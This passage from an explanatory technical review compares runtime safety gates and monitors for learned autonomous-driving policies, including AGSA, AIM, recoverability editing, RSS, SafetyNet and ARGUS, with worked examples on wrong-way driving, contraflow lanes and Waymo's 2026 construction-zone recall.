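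AGSA's test safety cost was three times that of the failure-detection gate, but this does not show that its policy drove less safely over the same distance. A shorter drive has fewer opportunities for collisions. Xue and colleagues explain the low safety cost of another method, GAIL, this way because it never completed a drive, and the same explanation probably applies to the failure-detection gate. Return is a rough stand-in for distance, because most of it comes from progress. For every 100 points of return, the safety cost was 2.2 with AGSA, 2.7 with the failure-detection gate, 22 with the uncertainty gate and 1.9 with plain imitation. AGSA's advantage is therefore in getting further rather than in driving especially safely, and its policy still failed 60% of its drives.

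The success rates measure how well each method trained a policy, and the methods differed in more than their gates. The failure-detection and uncertainty methods taught the policy to imitate the inexperienced students, while AGSA used the −1 rewards.

Xue and colleagues separated these effects by combining the other two gates with AGSA's method of training the policy. They ran the tests on simulated legged robots, with trained networks in place of people. The table gives average scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance.

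| Gate and training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| Failure detection, −1 rewards | 90 | 6 | 77 |
| Failure detection, imitation | 50 | 35 | 18 |
| Uncertainty, −1 rewards | 81 | 18 | 22 |
| Uncertainty, imitation | 21 | 22 | 22 |

Changing how the policy learned closed most of the gap between failure detection and AGSA on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d the difference came from the gate. The same comparison in MetaDrive would show how much of the 40% success rate came from AGSA's gate.

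### AIM and expected disagreement

AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), by Cai and colleagues, also learns a value, but its proxy value Q estimates how likely an expert is to object to the policy's action, now or soon, rather than the value of a drive. This makes AIM closer to SafeDAgger's classifier, which predicted deviations from a reference driver, than to a gate that compares two outcomes.

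The training examples are states in which the expert has driven. For each one, AIM compares the expert's action a_h with the action a_r that the current policy would take. The loss is the average of

(Q(s, a_h) + 1)² + f · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²,

where f is 1 if the squared difference between the actions exceeds a limit, and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes the score of the expert's action toward −1. The second pushes the score of the policy's action toward +1, but only while the two actions are far apart.

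Suppose the expert steers at −0.3 and the policy at +0.1, with a limit of 0.05 on the squared difference. The squared difference is 0.16, so training pushes the score of the policy's action toward +1. If the policy later learns to steer at −0.2, the squared difference drops to 0.01 and training stops pushing the score up. The expert's nearby action still has a target of −1, which tends to lower the score of the policy's action too. An ensemble's disagreement isn't tied to the expert's action in this way.

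Another loss passes scores backwards in time by pulling the score at each step toward 0.99 times the highest score available at the next step. A likely objection therefore raises the scores of the actions that lead to it. In MetaDrive, AIM's success rate was 82% with this loss and 57% without it.

Cai and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 steps of expert involvement. AIM reached 82%, close to the expert's 84%. EnsembleDAgger reached 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58%, while two human-gated methods reached 61% and 62%. All the interactive methods trained the policy by imitating the expert, so this is a cleaner comparison of gates than AGSA's driving study. The figures are averages over the best checkpoint from each of five runs, which probably overstates every method's performance.

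The expert here, however, was a neural network trained for 20 million steps, whereas in AGSA's study EnsembleDAgger learned from students with delayed controls. This difference may explain why EnsembleDAgger succeeded in 60% of drives here and in none there. The 0% success rate in AGSA's study is therefore not inherent to uncertainty gates.

The simulated expert also intervened whenever its action differed enough from the policy's. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people intervene after progress stalls, and they warn that simulations based only on the current state and action can lead to invalid conclusions. *UniIntervene* (2026), a system for training robots, instead bases its trigger on the recent trend in estimated value. When the trigger fires, it chooses a high-value goal and runs a learned recovery toward it. A person can take over if the recovery fails.

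### How AIM's requests fade

In a small test course with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM's requests for help decreased as the policy improved. After 2,000 training steps, they occurred only near the obstacles. After 3,000, they had stopped at the roadblock, and after 4,000 they had stopped entirely. ThriftyDAgger was still producing requests near both kinds of obstacle.

AIM's requests for help do not necessarily disappear as the policy improves. The gate requests help when a state's score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores for states the policy has already visited. As the policy improves, the scores fall, but so does the threshold, so about 5% of the stored states are always above it, however good the policy becomes. Requests can disappear only if the states the car now encounters score below the top 5% of stored scores. This is plausible on a short course that the policy has mastered.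 On ordinary roads that resembled the stored data, the gate would keep firing on about 5% of steps, so a car that has finished training would need a fixed threshold.

### Feasible and recoverable states

AGSA and AIM learn from human judgments or actions, but a gate can also be based on safety alone. It then depends on whether the policy will crash if it stays in control and whether something else can prevent the crash. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) expresses these two criteria as two sets of states.

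A policy's feasible set contains the states from which the car will stay safe forever if the policy is left in control. A state can be safe now but outside this set, for example if the car is a second from a wall and the policy will not turn. The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which another controller can safely bring the car back into it in a finite time.

To find the feasible set, Guan and Li start with every state that is currently safe. They remove each state from which one step of the policy leads out of the set, and repeat until nothing changes. The first round removes states one step from an unsafe state, the second removes those two steps away, and so on.

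The recovery equation then gives every state a score G(s):

- G(s) = 1 if s is in the feasible set.
- G(s) = 0 if s is unsafe, for example because the car has collided.
- G(s) = γ · max G(next state) otherwise, where the maximum is over all possible actions.

If the fastest safe return takes k steps, G(s) is γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, G(s) is about 0.95 for a state five steps from the feasible set. If no safe return exists, G(s) is 0.

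When the gate opens, the car executes

L(s) + g(s) · δ(s),

where L(s) is the policy's output, δ(s) is a learned correction and g(s) is 1 in the recoverable set and 0 in the feasible set. This fits the earlier switching equation if the fallback's action is L(s) + δ(s). The policy itself does not change, so its output stays exactly the same whenever the gate is closed.

In the override inequality, a recoverable state has p = 1 and q = 0 over an unlimited horizon, because the policy will certainly crash and the fallback certainly will not. Overriding is then worthwhile unless switching does more harm than the crash.

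### The highway with a construction zone

Guan and Li illustrate the method with a car on a highway that has an on-ramp and a construction zone. The car moves forward at a constant speed and can control only its sideways motion. The original policy steers the car towards the centre of the main road when the car is near it, but away from it everywhere else.

Suppose, with invented distances, that this policy works within 0.5 metres of the centreline, and that a correction can move the car 0.2 metres sideways per step. The construction zone blocks everything more than 1 metre from the centreline and begins eight steps ahead. A car 1.5 metres from the centreline is safe for now, but the original policy will steer it further out and into the construction zone. Corrections can bring it back to 0.5 metres in five steps, so the state is recoverable. If the construction zone were only two steps away,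 the car would still be 1.1 metres from the centreline on reaching it, so corrections could not keep the car out.

In Guan and Li's simulation, the feasible set shrank during training to a strip near the centreline. The recoverable set then grew outward from that strip as the correction improved.

Some states on the on-ramp belonged to neither set, although a different policy could have stayed safe there. The car could not get from those states to the part of the main road that the original policy could handle. The gate is not designed to open in such states, so the original policy would keep driving toward a crash. This is a drawback of defining recovery as a return to the original policy. A fallback that could stop the car safely, or at least make the crash less severe, would be better than no override.

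### Results on nuPlan

Guan and Li tested the method in 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, including many rare and hazardous ones. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The edited policy was safe in 117 of those, which is the reported 48% reduction in safety incidents. However, it failed in 13 of the 1,464 scenarios that the original policy had completed safely. Unsafe scenarios therefore fell from 244 to 140, a net reduction of 43%.

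For comparison, Guan and Li used reinforcement learning to retrain the whole policy on the same hazardous training scenarios. This repaired 45.5% of the unsafe scenarios but made 593 of the safe ones unsafe. The original policy clearly retained more of its ability when changes were restricted to states where the gate opens.

The gate intervened in 83% of the originally unsafe scenarios (about 202) and 6% of the safe ones (about 85), so the policy would have failed in roughly 70% of the scenarios with an intervention. The method prevented failure in 48% of failing scenarios and caused it in 0.9% of successful ones. By the earlier break-even formula, it prevents more failures than it causes only if the policy fails in more than about 1.8% of scenarios. The original policy failed in 14% of this test set, but a good policy on everyday roads would fail far less often. The gate would then need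 to cause fewer failures in otherwise successful drives, probably by intervening less readily.

In one scenario, the car was approaching a red light when another vehicle entered its path from the side. The original policy slowed down and collided after 14.1 seconds. The edited policy intervened three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and avoided the collision mainly by speeding up. Removing either of the first two interventions led to a crash, while removing the third only reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles from 53 to 45 centimetres. The other vehicle followed its recorded path, so it could not react to the car's new behaviour. The definition of safety covers only collisions and leaving the drivable area, so a correction that ran a red light would still count as safe.

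### What the guarantees require

Each guarantee depends on something that the gate has to estimate. For AGSA, Xue and colleagues prove that the human and the policy, switching under the gate's control, earn on average at least

(the better of the two drivers' returns) − 2ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state and action. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 20,000ε. If true rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, the discounted return can never exceed 100. An error of 0.005 in a single state is then enough to make the guarantee empty, because it promises only a return of at least zero.

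The proof also assumes that the gate learns from the preference rewards alone, whereas AGSA adds the verdicts. The reward model is also least reliable where the gate relies on it. When Xue and colleagues used it to train the policy directly, the average score on Hopper dropped from 94 to −3. They attribute this to the model being trained on human driving, which makes it inaccurate for the states and actions that the policy produces. These errors may matter less for a gate, since it compares only two options. AGSA's results on the legged robots support this, but they cover only a few tasks, and the theorem does not imply it.

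TS2C has a tighter bound, but it requires accurate estimates of the fallback's long-term value, and its value networks can all be wrong in the same way, just as the copies of a policy can.

Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or recoverable set. Their proof assumes that the current state and action determine the next state. In traffic, the driver ahead may or may not brake, and the car cannot always determine which from its sensors. If the feasible set had to allow for everything other drivers could do, it might be almost empty, because a nearby car can nearly always swerve too late for anyone to avoid it.

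In practice, two networks estimate whether a state is feasible and whether it is recoverable. The gate opens when the feasibility score is below 0.3 and the recoverability score is at least 0.1, and it closes when feasibility rises above 0.9. The feasibility network learns from simulated drives of limited length, so if a drive ends one second before a crash, all its states are labelled safe. Such errors lead to missed alarms, but the 13 ruined scenarios probably include false alarms too. If the feasible and recoverable sets were known exactly, the gate would never have opened in a state from which the policy could stay safe forever.

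## Checking the planned path against rules and physics

Guan and Li's gate relies on neural networks to estimate whether the car can stay safe, and nobody can check those estimates by reading the networks. An engineer can instead write the condition down. A rule-based gate takes the path the policy has planned, predicts where other road users will be, and fires if the path breaks a stated condition, such as overlapping with another car or crossing a stop line on red. If C(s) is the set of paths that meet every condition in state s, then

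g(s) = 1 if the planned path is outside C(s), and 0 otherwise.

This formula does not include the policy's confidence, so a plan to drive through a red light triggers the gate whether that confidence is high or low.

### The Simplex design

Many gates of this kind follow Simplex, a design from the 1990s for upgrading control software while a system is running. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes it as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is at risk. Here the high-performance controller is the learned policy, which is untrusted because nobody has proved that it is safe. A switching test decides whether the learned policy or the baseline controller drives. The baseline is trusted because it is simple enough to verify.

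The gate has to hand over to the trusted controller while that controller can still avoid a collision. Suppose the controller can only brake, at 6 m/s², and the car is approaching a stopped lorry at 20 m/s. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres. If the test runs every tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres between tests, so the controller has to take over once the gap drops below about 35 metres. At 34 metres, one more step under the policy would leave 32, less than the car needs to stop.

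Engineers then need a proof only for the trusted controller and the test, so they can retrain the policy without redoing the proof.

### A safe following distance

When the vehicle ahead is moving, the test also has to allow for how it might brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, gives a minimum gap for this case:

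d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max).

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car may brake as hard as b_max. If the formula gives a negative value, the minimum gap is zero.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s², stopping in 20²/16 = 25 metres. During its response time of 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s², covering 10 + 0.25 metres and reaching 21 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

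That is about two seconds of travel, and more than two-thirds of it comes from assuming that the rear car brakes more weakly than the car in front. If both cars could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the gap would be less than 13 metres. Assuming weak braking lets the rear car slow down gently, which is easier on the traffic behind. But somebody has to choose the braking figure, and the guarantee holds only if the real cars stay within it. In busy traffic, other drivers will also move into a 40-metre gap, which breaks the condition even though the policy made no error. RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and limited visibility.

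### From safety cages to SafetyNet

Early systems for learned policies used simpler measures. In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues put two "safety cages" around a neural network that controlled the accelerator and brake on a simulated highway. One cage used time headway, the gap to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. The other used time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. Both measures are useful. If two cars are 10 metres apart and both travelling at 30 m/s, for example, the time-to-collision is infinite, but the headway is only a third of a second.

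When the risk was too high, the cages set a minimum level of braking, and the car applied the stronger of that minimum and the network's braking. This makes them a filter in the narrow sense, because the car could still use the network's output. A deliberately weak network crashed six times in ten hours without the cages and never with them, although they intervened for only 14.4 seconds in total. A better network never triggered them. All the tests involved following one vehicle in a lane.

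*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) extended the checks to city driving and controlled a real car in downtown San Francisco. Its planner learned from 300 hours of human driving. Software checks each planned path against the car's physical limits, traffic rules such as red lights and right of way, and the predicted positions of other road users. If a path fails, the system generates simple alternatives along the lane, which hold a speed, keep a distance or stop. It discards any that fail the same checks and picks the one of the rest that is closest to the original path. The system tests the fallback as well as the policy before switching, so it gives at least a rough idea of q.

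| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Much slower than the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Adding training data had reduced the planner's collisions only slowly, and the checks reduced them more. But the car still had a collision about every 220 miles, counting any gap under 5 centimetres as a collision, and it fell behind the human driver more often than it did without the checks.

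### The case for rules

Rules are attractive because engineers write them separately from the learned policy, so a flaw in the policy's training cannot corrupt them, and because regulators can read and dispute them. Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous-vehicle research at NVIDIA, has said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers can't design and verify them part by part. Adding a rule layer gives engineers a part small enough to verify. The layer also needs no recorded crashes and, unlike a failure predictor, does not become outdated when the policy changes.

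Checking the planned path against rules and physics works only if the rules cover the policy's dangerous mistakes, the car perceives the scene correctly, and the checker doesn't share the policy's errors.

A checker can be much less effective if it shares the policy's errors. Suppose the policy plans a dangerous path in one situation out of 1,000, and the checker misses one in 100 of those paths. If the errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 100,000 situations. But suppose a tenth of the dangerous paths come from overlooking an object, and the checker uses the same object detector as the policy. All of those paths get through, and the rate of missed dangerous paths rises to about one in 9,200 situations.

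### How much a short list of rules can catch

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that checks for three hazards: a predicted collision, a failure to stop at a stop sign or red light, and a car that has stalled where it has no reason to stop. To predict collisions, the gate projects every vehicle three seconds ahead at its current steering and acceleration, and draws a box around each predicted position. Because prediction errors accumulate, the boxes around other vehicles grow to as much as twice their original dimensions. The gate fires if four of the last five checks found a collision that the policy's newer plans did not delay. A rule-based driving program then steers around obstacles and adjusts the speed until the policy's plans have been free of hazards for 20 checks in a row.

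The table gives collisions per kilometre for three learned policies on 220 simulated routes. In the last column, the gate used exact positions from the simulator instead of cameras.

| Policy | Alone | With ARGUS | With ARGUS and exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

The gate roughly halved the collisions. Exact information eliminated the remaining stop-signal violations but only a few of the remaining collisions, so poor perception was not the main reason cars still crashed in this test.

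Wang and colleagues offer a proof that the car stays safe if its perception and its model of vehicle motion are accurate. But the proof covers only the hazards on their list, and for the fallback it shows only that the car will not stall or rear-end a vehicle ahead. It doesn't cover another driver swerving into the side of the car. Some of the remaining collisions may be of this kind, since the gate assumes nobody changes course.

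About 64% of the gate's takeovers came within the three seconds before a violation, and the gate missed about 6% of violations. Its precision was much higher than that of the monitors in earlier sections, but the policies it was tested on collided eight to eleven times per kilometre, and precision drops as failures become rarer.

Wang and colleagues also list cases their rules don't cover. They could add rules for illegal U-turns and streets that are closed at certain hours, but sensor faults and control delays would need a different method.

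### Commands that lead to a dead end

A command can be safe and break no driving rule when it is issued, yet make the trip impossible to complete, for example by skipping a required checkpoint or using up the remaining fuel. Tsai and Hariri's gate predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if any step is unsafe or leaves the trip impossible to complete.

In a simple highway simulator, a car given deliberately faulty commands completed 44% of its missions without a gate and 73% with this one. A Simplex-style gate that checked only driving safety detected none of the faults, and the car again completed 44%. Checking further ahead raised the success rate from 52% at one step to 72% at four.

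The fallback had taken over in all 30 missions that still failed, but it could only follow its lane and slow down, so a better test would not have helped much. Of these missions, 24 also involved a driving-safety failure.

### When the checker uses the policy's eyes

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer set of rules. Its checker gives each place around the car a risk score. Driving in an oncoming lane adds 3, entering a junction without right of way adds up to 4, and being close to another vehicle adds more. If the total exceeds 0.7 anywhere along the planned path, control passes to a planner that searches for the least risky path.

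The rules have priorities, so an exception can outrank a general rule. By default, the car has right of way at a junction. It loses that right when an ambulance approaches but regains it once the car is inside the junction, though the ambulance still adds to the risk score. Anyone can read the rule about regaining right of way and question whether it is wise, which they couldn't do if it were encoded in a network's weights.

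The researchers tested the system in 160 simulated runs in which another vehicle ran a red light. The policy alone hit a vehicle in 48 runs, compared with 5 when the checker could intervene. But the combined system also hit trees or fences in 7 runs, which the policy alone never did, because the fallback planned sharper turns than the car could make. If no run had both kinds of collision, the number of runs with a collision fell from 48 to 12, a 75% reduction. The reported 89% reduction counts only collisions with vehicles. A newer learned policy with no checker hit a vehicle in 8 runs and never hit anything beside the road.

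The checker gets the positions of other vehicles from the policy's own object detector, so it misses any car the detector misses. The simulator supplied the map, the vehicles' speeds and lanes, and which were ambulances, so the test shows little about how perception errors would affect the system on a road. The system also ran slower than real time.

The check is also limited by the length of the policy's planned path, which extends only 12.5 metres ahead. At 15 m/s, stopping takes 14 metres even at the fallback's maximum braking of 8 m/s², so by the time a hazard appears on the checked path, braking alone may not avoid it.

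Separate sensors, such as the radar of Volvo's own braking system on the Tempe car, would make the errors more independent.

### Checking a path against the model's own reasoning

With a reasoning model such as Alpamayo 1.5, a monitor can also check whether the path matches the model's written explanation, but this is useful only if the explanation is right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people judge 150 of these explanations, and a third were unreliable. The usual fault was a claim that the scene did not support, such as describing a car in the next lane as "ahead". Only 16 of 42 explanations involving lane changes were reliable.

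Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path they came with. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, though most mismatched paths were safe.

The best monitor used a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, to compare the text with the path. It worked better when it was also given the path's position relative to the lane. In one case, the text described a nudge to the left on a bend to the right. The car did move left within the lane, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading, so the path appeared to contradict the text.

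This monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four matching paths. As a safety alarm, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple rule did worse in the same test, flagging four of the unsafe paths and 33 of the safe ones. The rule raised an alarm if another road user was inside the area the car could reach within two seconds.

Most of the models were too slow to check every plan. One took 3.75 seconds per check, long enough for the car to make about 38 new plans. A faster model took a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths. Yu and colleagues also removed the unreliable explanations by hand, which would not be possible while the car is driving.

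Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss cases where the policy outputs a bad reason and a path consistent with it. The same model produces both the explanation and the path, so the check lacks the independence that makes rules attractive.

### NVIDIA's parallel systems

Rule-based checks are also part of production cars. NVIDIA describes its software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. For robotaxis, it describes a layer of "deterministic, rule-based functions" that includes automatic emergency braking. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo. According to NVIDIA's safety report, if heavy rain or another change takes the car outside the conditions its system can handle, the system hands control to the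 driver, or stops the car safely if the danger is significant.

Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, has given the clearest public description of the switch. TechInformed (2026) quotes him as saying that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". If so, the switch depends at least partly on confidence, and it would share some of the weaknesses of an uncertainty gate unless the evaluator also checked the path itself.

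None of these accounts explains how the evaluator measures confidence, what threshold it uses, which rules it applies or how often it switches. They also leave unclear whether the two systems share cameras or object detectors, so outsiders cannot tell how independent their errors are. The CLA also has the driver as a fallback. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), Mercedes's chief executive, Ola Källenius, calls it a level two system, which means the driver has to supervise it.

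### Rules that are too strict

Vitelli and colleagues argue that engineers can write rules to check a learned policy's path even if they can't write rules to replace the policy, because checking a path is much easier than choosing one. Ruling out a collision takes far less engineering than balancing comfort, progress and caution in every situation. This argument is convincing for a parked car or the edge of the road, but less so for a pedestrian who might step off the kerb, because the check is then only as reliable as the prediction of what the pedestrian will do.

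Designers can allow for bad predictions by making the rules stricter, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues tried different sizes for ARGUS's safety boxes on ten routes. Without enlargement, the gate missed a third of the violations. With the chosen sizes, it missed none, and the car completed 60% of the routes successfully. With still larger boxes, the gate also missed none, but the share of justified takeovers fell from 67% to 43% and the success rate to 20%.

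Breaking a rule is also not always dangerous. Crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry may be illegal but safe, and a gate that forbade it could leave the car stuck. Hard braking is justified if the car is about to run out of stopping distance, but if it is about to cross a painted line on an empty road, slowing down or asking the driver is enough.

Engineers can also write exceptions, as Janssen and colleagues do with their priorities, but the car has to recognise when an exception applies. For example, a rule against driving in oncoming lanes needs an exception for roadworks that send traffic along a contraflow lane. If the car misreads the cones, it may refuse to enter a lane it should use, or accept a path that leads into oncoming traffic.

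## Two hard cases: wrong-way driving and dangerous zones

Driving in an oncoming lane can be the correct response to roadworks or the start of a head-on crash. Similarly, a car passing close to a work zone may be driving normally or about to enter it. Both situations are hard for gates because the usual warning signs don't reliably indicate danger. A policy's output may be perfectly steady while the car is on the wrong side of the road, and the surroundings near a dangerous zone look alarming even when the policy is handling them well.

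### One simulated drive at four moments

Xue and colleagues motivate AGSA with one drive in MetaDrive. They plot how likely two gates were to request human help at four moments in the drive. One gate is EnsembleDAgger's uncertainty gate, and the other is a failure detector trained on people's decisions to intervene.

At t1 the car is safe, and they report no problem with either gate. At t2 and t3 it is in danger because it points the wrong way, but the uncertainty gate gives a low probability of requesting help at t2, which is a miss. At t4 the car is safe with a dangerous zone nearby, but the failure detector gives a high probability, which is a false alarm.

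The paper reports no error by the uncertainty gate at t3, so the gate seems to have raised the alarm late rather than not at all. A late alarm may not help much, because a car that already points the wrong way can leave the road or hit another vehicle within a second or two. The paper's term for the fault, "incorrect vehicle direction", covers a car heading for the kerb as well as one driving against traffic.

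Xue and colleagues say the miss occurs because the uncertainty score follows the complexity of the surroundings, which often does not match where the danger is. On an empty, straight road, the copies of the policy disagree little, whichever way the car is facing.

They attribute the false alarm to the people who taught the failure detector, who were probably too cautious near dangerous zones. That is plausible, but the detector might instead have learned to respond to the zone itself, regardless of what the car was doing. Engineers could test this by having the car approach the same zone twice, once on a safe path and once on a path into it. If the detector's score was equally high both times, it would be responding to the zone. If the score was higher on the bad path but above the alarm threshold on both, overcautious teachers would be the better explanation, and raising the threshold might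 help.

### A car ahead that turns suddenly

Cai and colleagues motivate AIM with two more MetaDrive drives in which the uncertainty gate makes both kinds of error. In the first, a half-trained policy is following another car when that car suddenly turns right. The human supervisor thinks an intervention is necessary, but the variance across the ensemble stays below the threshold. In the second, a more capable policy is going round a curve. The supervisor is happy to let it continue, but the variance rises above the threshold and triggers a request for help.

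No fixed threshold would correct both errors, because the variance was higher at the curve than at the sudden turn. Any threshold low enough to catch the turn would also raise a false alarm at the curve. AIM instead uses a score that falls as the policy's actions get closer to the expert's, so a curve the policy has mastered no longer triggers requests.

Cai and colleagues smoothed the plotted curves with a 20-step running average. If the variance jumped for only four steps when the car ahead turned, the plot would show the jump at about a fifth of its real height. A gate that used the unsmoothed values might have fired briefly.

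Still, there is good reason to expect an ensemble to miss such a turn. Until the other car moves, the scene looks like ordinary traffic, and every copy has learned to keep following. More training data might not make the other driver's turn predictable. A rule-based check that assumes other vehicles will hold their present course, as ARGUS does, would also react only after the turn had begun. A minimum following distance offers some protection earlier because it does not depend on predicting the turn.

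### Why three drives do not give an error rate

In both papers, the researchers chose drives that show the weakness their method is meant to fix. Such drives are easy to find even for a fairly good gate. The better of the two uncertainty measures that Michelmore and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.77, so a random safe case would get a higher uncertainty score than a random failure case 23% of the time. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, this would happen in 1% of pairs, and someone who looked through a few hundred pairs would probably find an example.

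The three drives show that these errors can happen, and the explanations for them are reasonable. But the drives don't establish how often an uncertainty gate misses wrong-way driving, how often a failure detector raises a false alarm near a dangerous zone, or whether one gate is better than the other.

### Five copies agree on the wrong carriageway

In a hypothetical wrong-way case, a car waits in a side street to turn left onto a divided road in the United States, where traffic drives on the right. It should cross the near carriageway and turn into the far one, but it turns into the near one and drives in the middle of a lane, against the direction of traffic. The road is straight and empty.

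Five copies of the policy now output steering angles of 0.1°, 0.0°, −0.1°, 0.1° and −0.1°. Their mean is 0° and their variance is 0.008, less than half the variance on the familiar bend in the earlier example. This is far below the threshold of 1, so the gate does not fire. The copies agree because all five correctly compute how to stay in this lane, but none evaluates whether the car should be in it.

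The copies can all make the same mistake as early as the turn itself. Most recorded left turns may fit a simple pattern, such as turning until the lane lines are parallel to the car. A copy that has learned only this pattern will do well on nearly all of them but can turn onto the wrong side of a divided road when the median is hard to see. Suppose each copy chooses the wrong carriageway at 10% of such junctions. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together at one junction in 100,000. If half of each copy's errors come from the shared pattern, all five are wrong together at about one junction in 20. Adding a sixth copy trained on the same recordings would hardly lower that rate.

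A novelty score may not detect wrong-way driving either, because the wrong carriageway has the same surface, lane width and lane lines as the correct one. In the US, the yellow line that normally marks the left edge of the carriageway appears on the right, and most signs face away. These differences take up few pixels, so they would add little to an autoencoder's average reconstruction error.

A failure predictor's response to wrong-way driving depends on its training labels. If it learned to predict crashes within two seconds, it will rate driving on an empty wrong carriageway as safe, because no crash follows in that time. It should raise an alarm when an oncoming car gets close enough, but that leaves little time to act. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), they are 120 metres apart two seconds before they meet. Braking at 6 m/s², each needs 75 metres to stop, or 150 metres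 in total. Even if both drivers brake immediately, each car is still moving at about 13 m/s (48 km/h) when they collide. The best time to act is before the other car appears, but this predictor gives no warning then.

A gate that compares long-term values can act earlier. With the earlier figures of 10,000 units of harm for a crash and 50 for a switch, ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a certain crash 30 seconds ahead still counts for about 490 units. Switching would therefore be worthwhile if the fallback could prevent the crash. But the value network must have learned that driving the wrong way on this road leads to a crash, and wrong-way drives are rare in training data.

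Wrong-way driving is particularly difficult for AGSA because people give verdicts only after the gate has requested help. If the gate never requests help on a wrong carriageway, it gets no verdicts there. Exploration during training, or the rewards learned from people's preferences, would have to prompt the first request. AIM does better if an expert has already driven from a similar position, because its score, unlike variance, does not fall just because the place has become familiar.

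The simplest remedy is a map. If θ_car is the direction the car is heading and θ_lane is the legal direction of its lane, the gate can fire when

cos(θ_car − θ_lane) < 0,

which means that the two directions differ by more than 90°. On the wrong carriageway they differ by 180°, and the cosine is −1. The check works on an empty road and makes no use of the policy's confidence. It does need to know which carriageway the car is on. If the positioning error is wider than the median, the system may place the car on the far carriageway, where its heading would be legal, and the check will miss the error.

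### The contraflow lane

The same gate can fail at roadworks. When one carriageway is closed, the road authority may send its traffic along part of the other, in a contraflow lane separated from oncoming vehicles by cones or barriers. Suppose the policy correctly follows the signs and cones into that lane. The map still has the old lane directions, so the cosine is −1 again and the gate fires, blocking the correct action. If the fallback then tries to return the car to the carriageway shown on the map for its direction of travel, it will steer toward the roadworks.

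Adding the uncertainty gate does not necessarily solve the problem. If the policy's training data included many contraflow lanes, its copies agree, just as they did on the wrong carriageway.

| Situation | Ensemble | Map check | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong carriageway | No alarm | Alarm | Override |
| Familiar kind of contraflow lane | No alarm | Alarm | Leave the policy in control |

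The two gates give the same pair of outputs in both situations, so no rule for combining those outputs can tell the situations apart. If the policy has seen few contraflow lanes, its copies may disagree there. The uncertainty gate would then fire where the policy is right and stay off where it is wrong, and a rule that required both gates to agree before an override would give the wrong decision in both situations.

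The map check is harder to use on its own when wrong-way driving is much rarer than unmapped contraflow lanes. Suppose a fleet meets an unmapped contraflow lane once in 10,000 kilometres, and its policy takes the wrong carriageway once in a million kilometres. Over a million kilometres, the check fires 101 times, and 100 of those alarms are false. If the fallback rescues 90% of the wrong-way drives, then by the earlier break-even formula it must ruin fewer than 0.9% of the contraflow drives, even before counting the harm done by switching. A gentle reduction in speed might meet that limit, but a sudden stop in a narrow lane with traffic behind might not.

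The gate lacks information about whether the lane is open today to traffic in the car's direction. Temporary signs, cones, a live feed of closures and the movement of other vehicles can all help establish this. Each can be wrong, so a designer would want at least two sources that do not fail for the same reason. If the policy and the gate both rely on one camera's reading of the cones, a single misreading can cause the policy to steer into oncoming traffic and the gate to allow it.

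### Waymo's construction-zone entries

The same fact was missing when Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. Waymo describes the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that the road authority had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

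Waymo halted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, the software might have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

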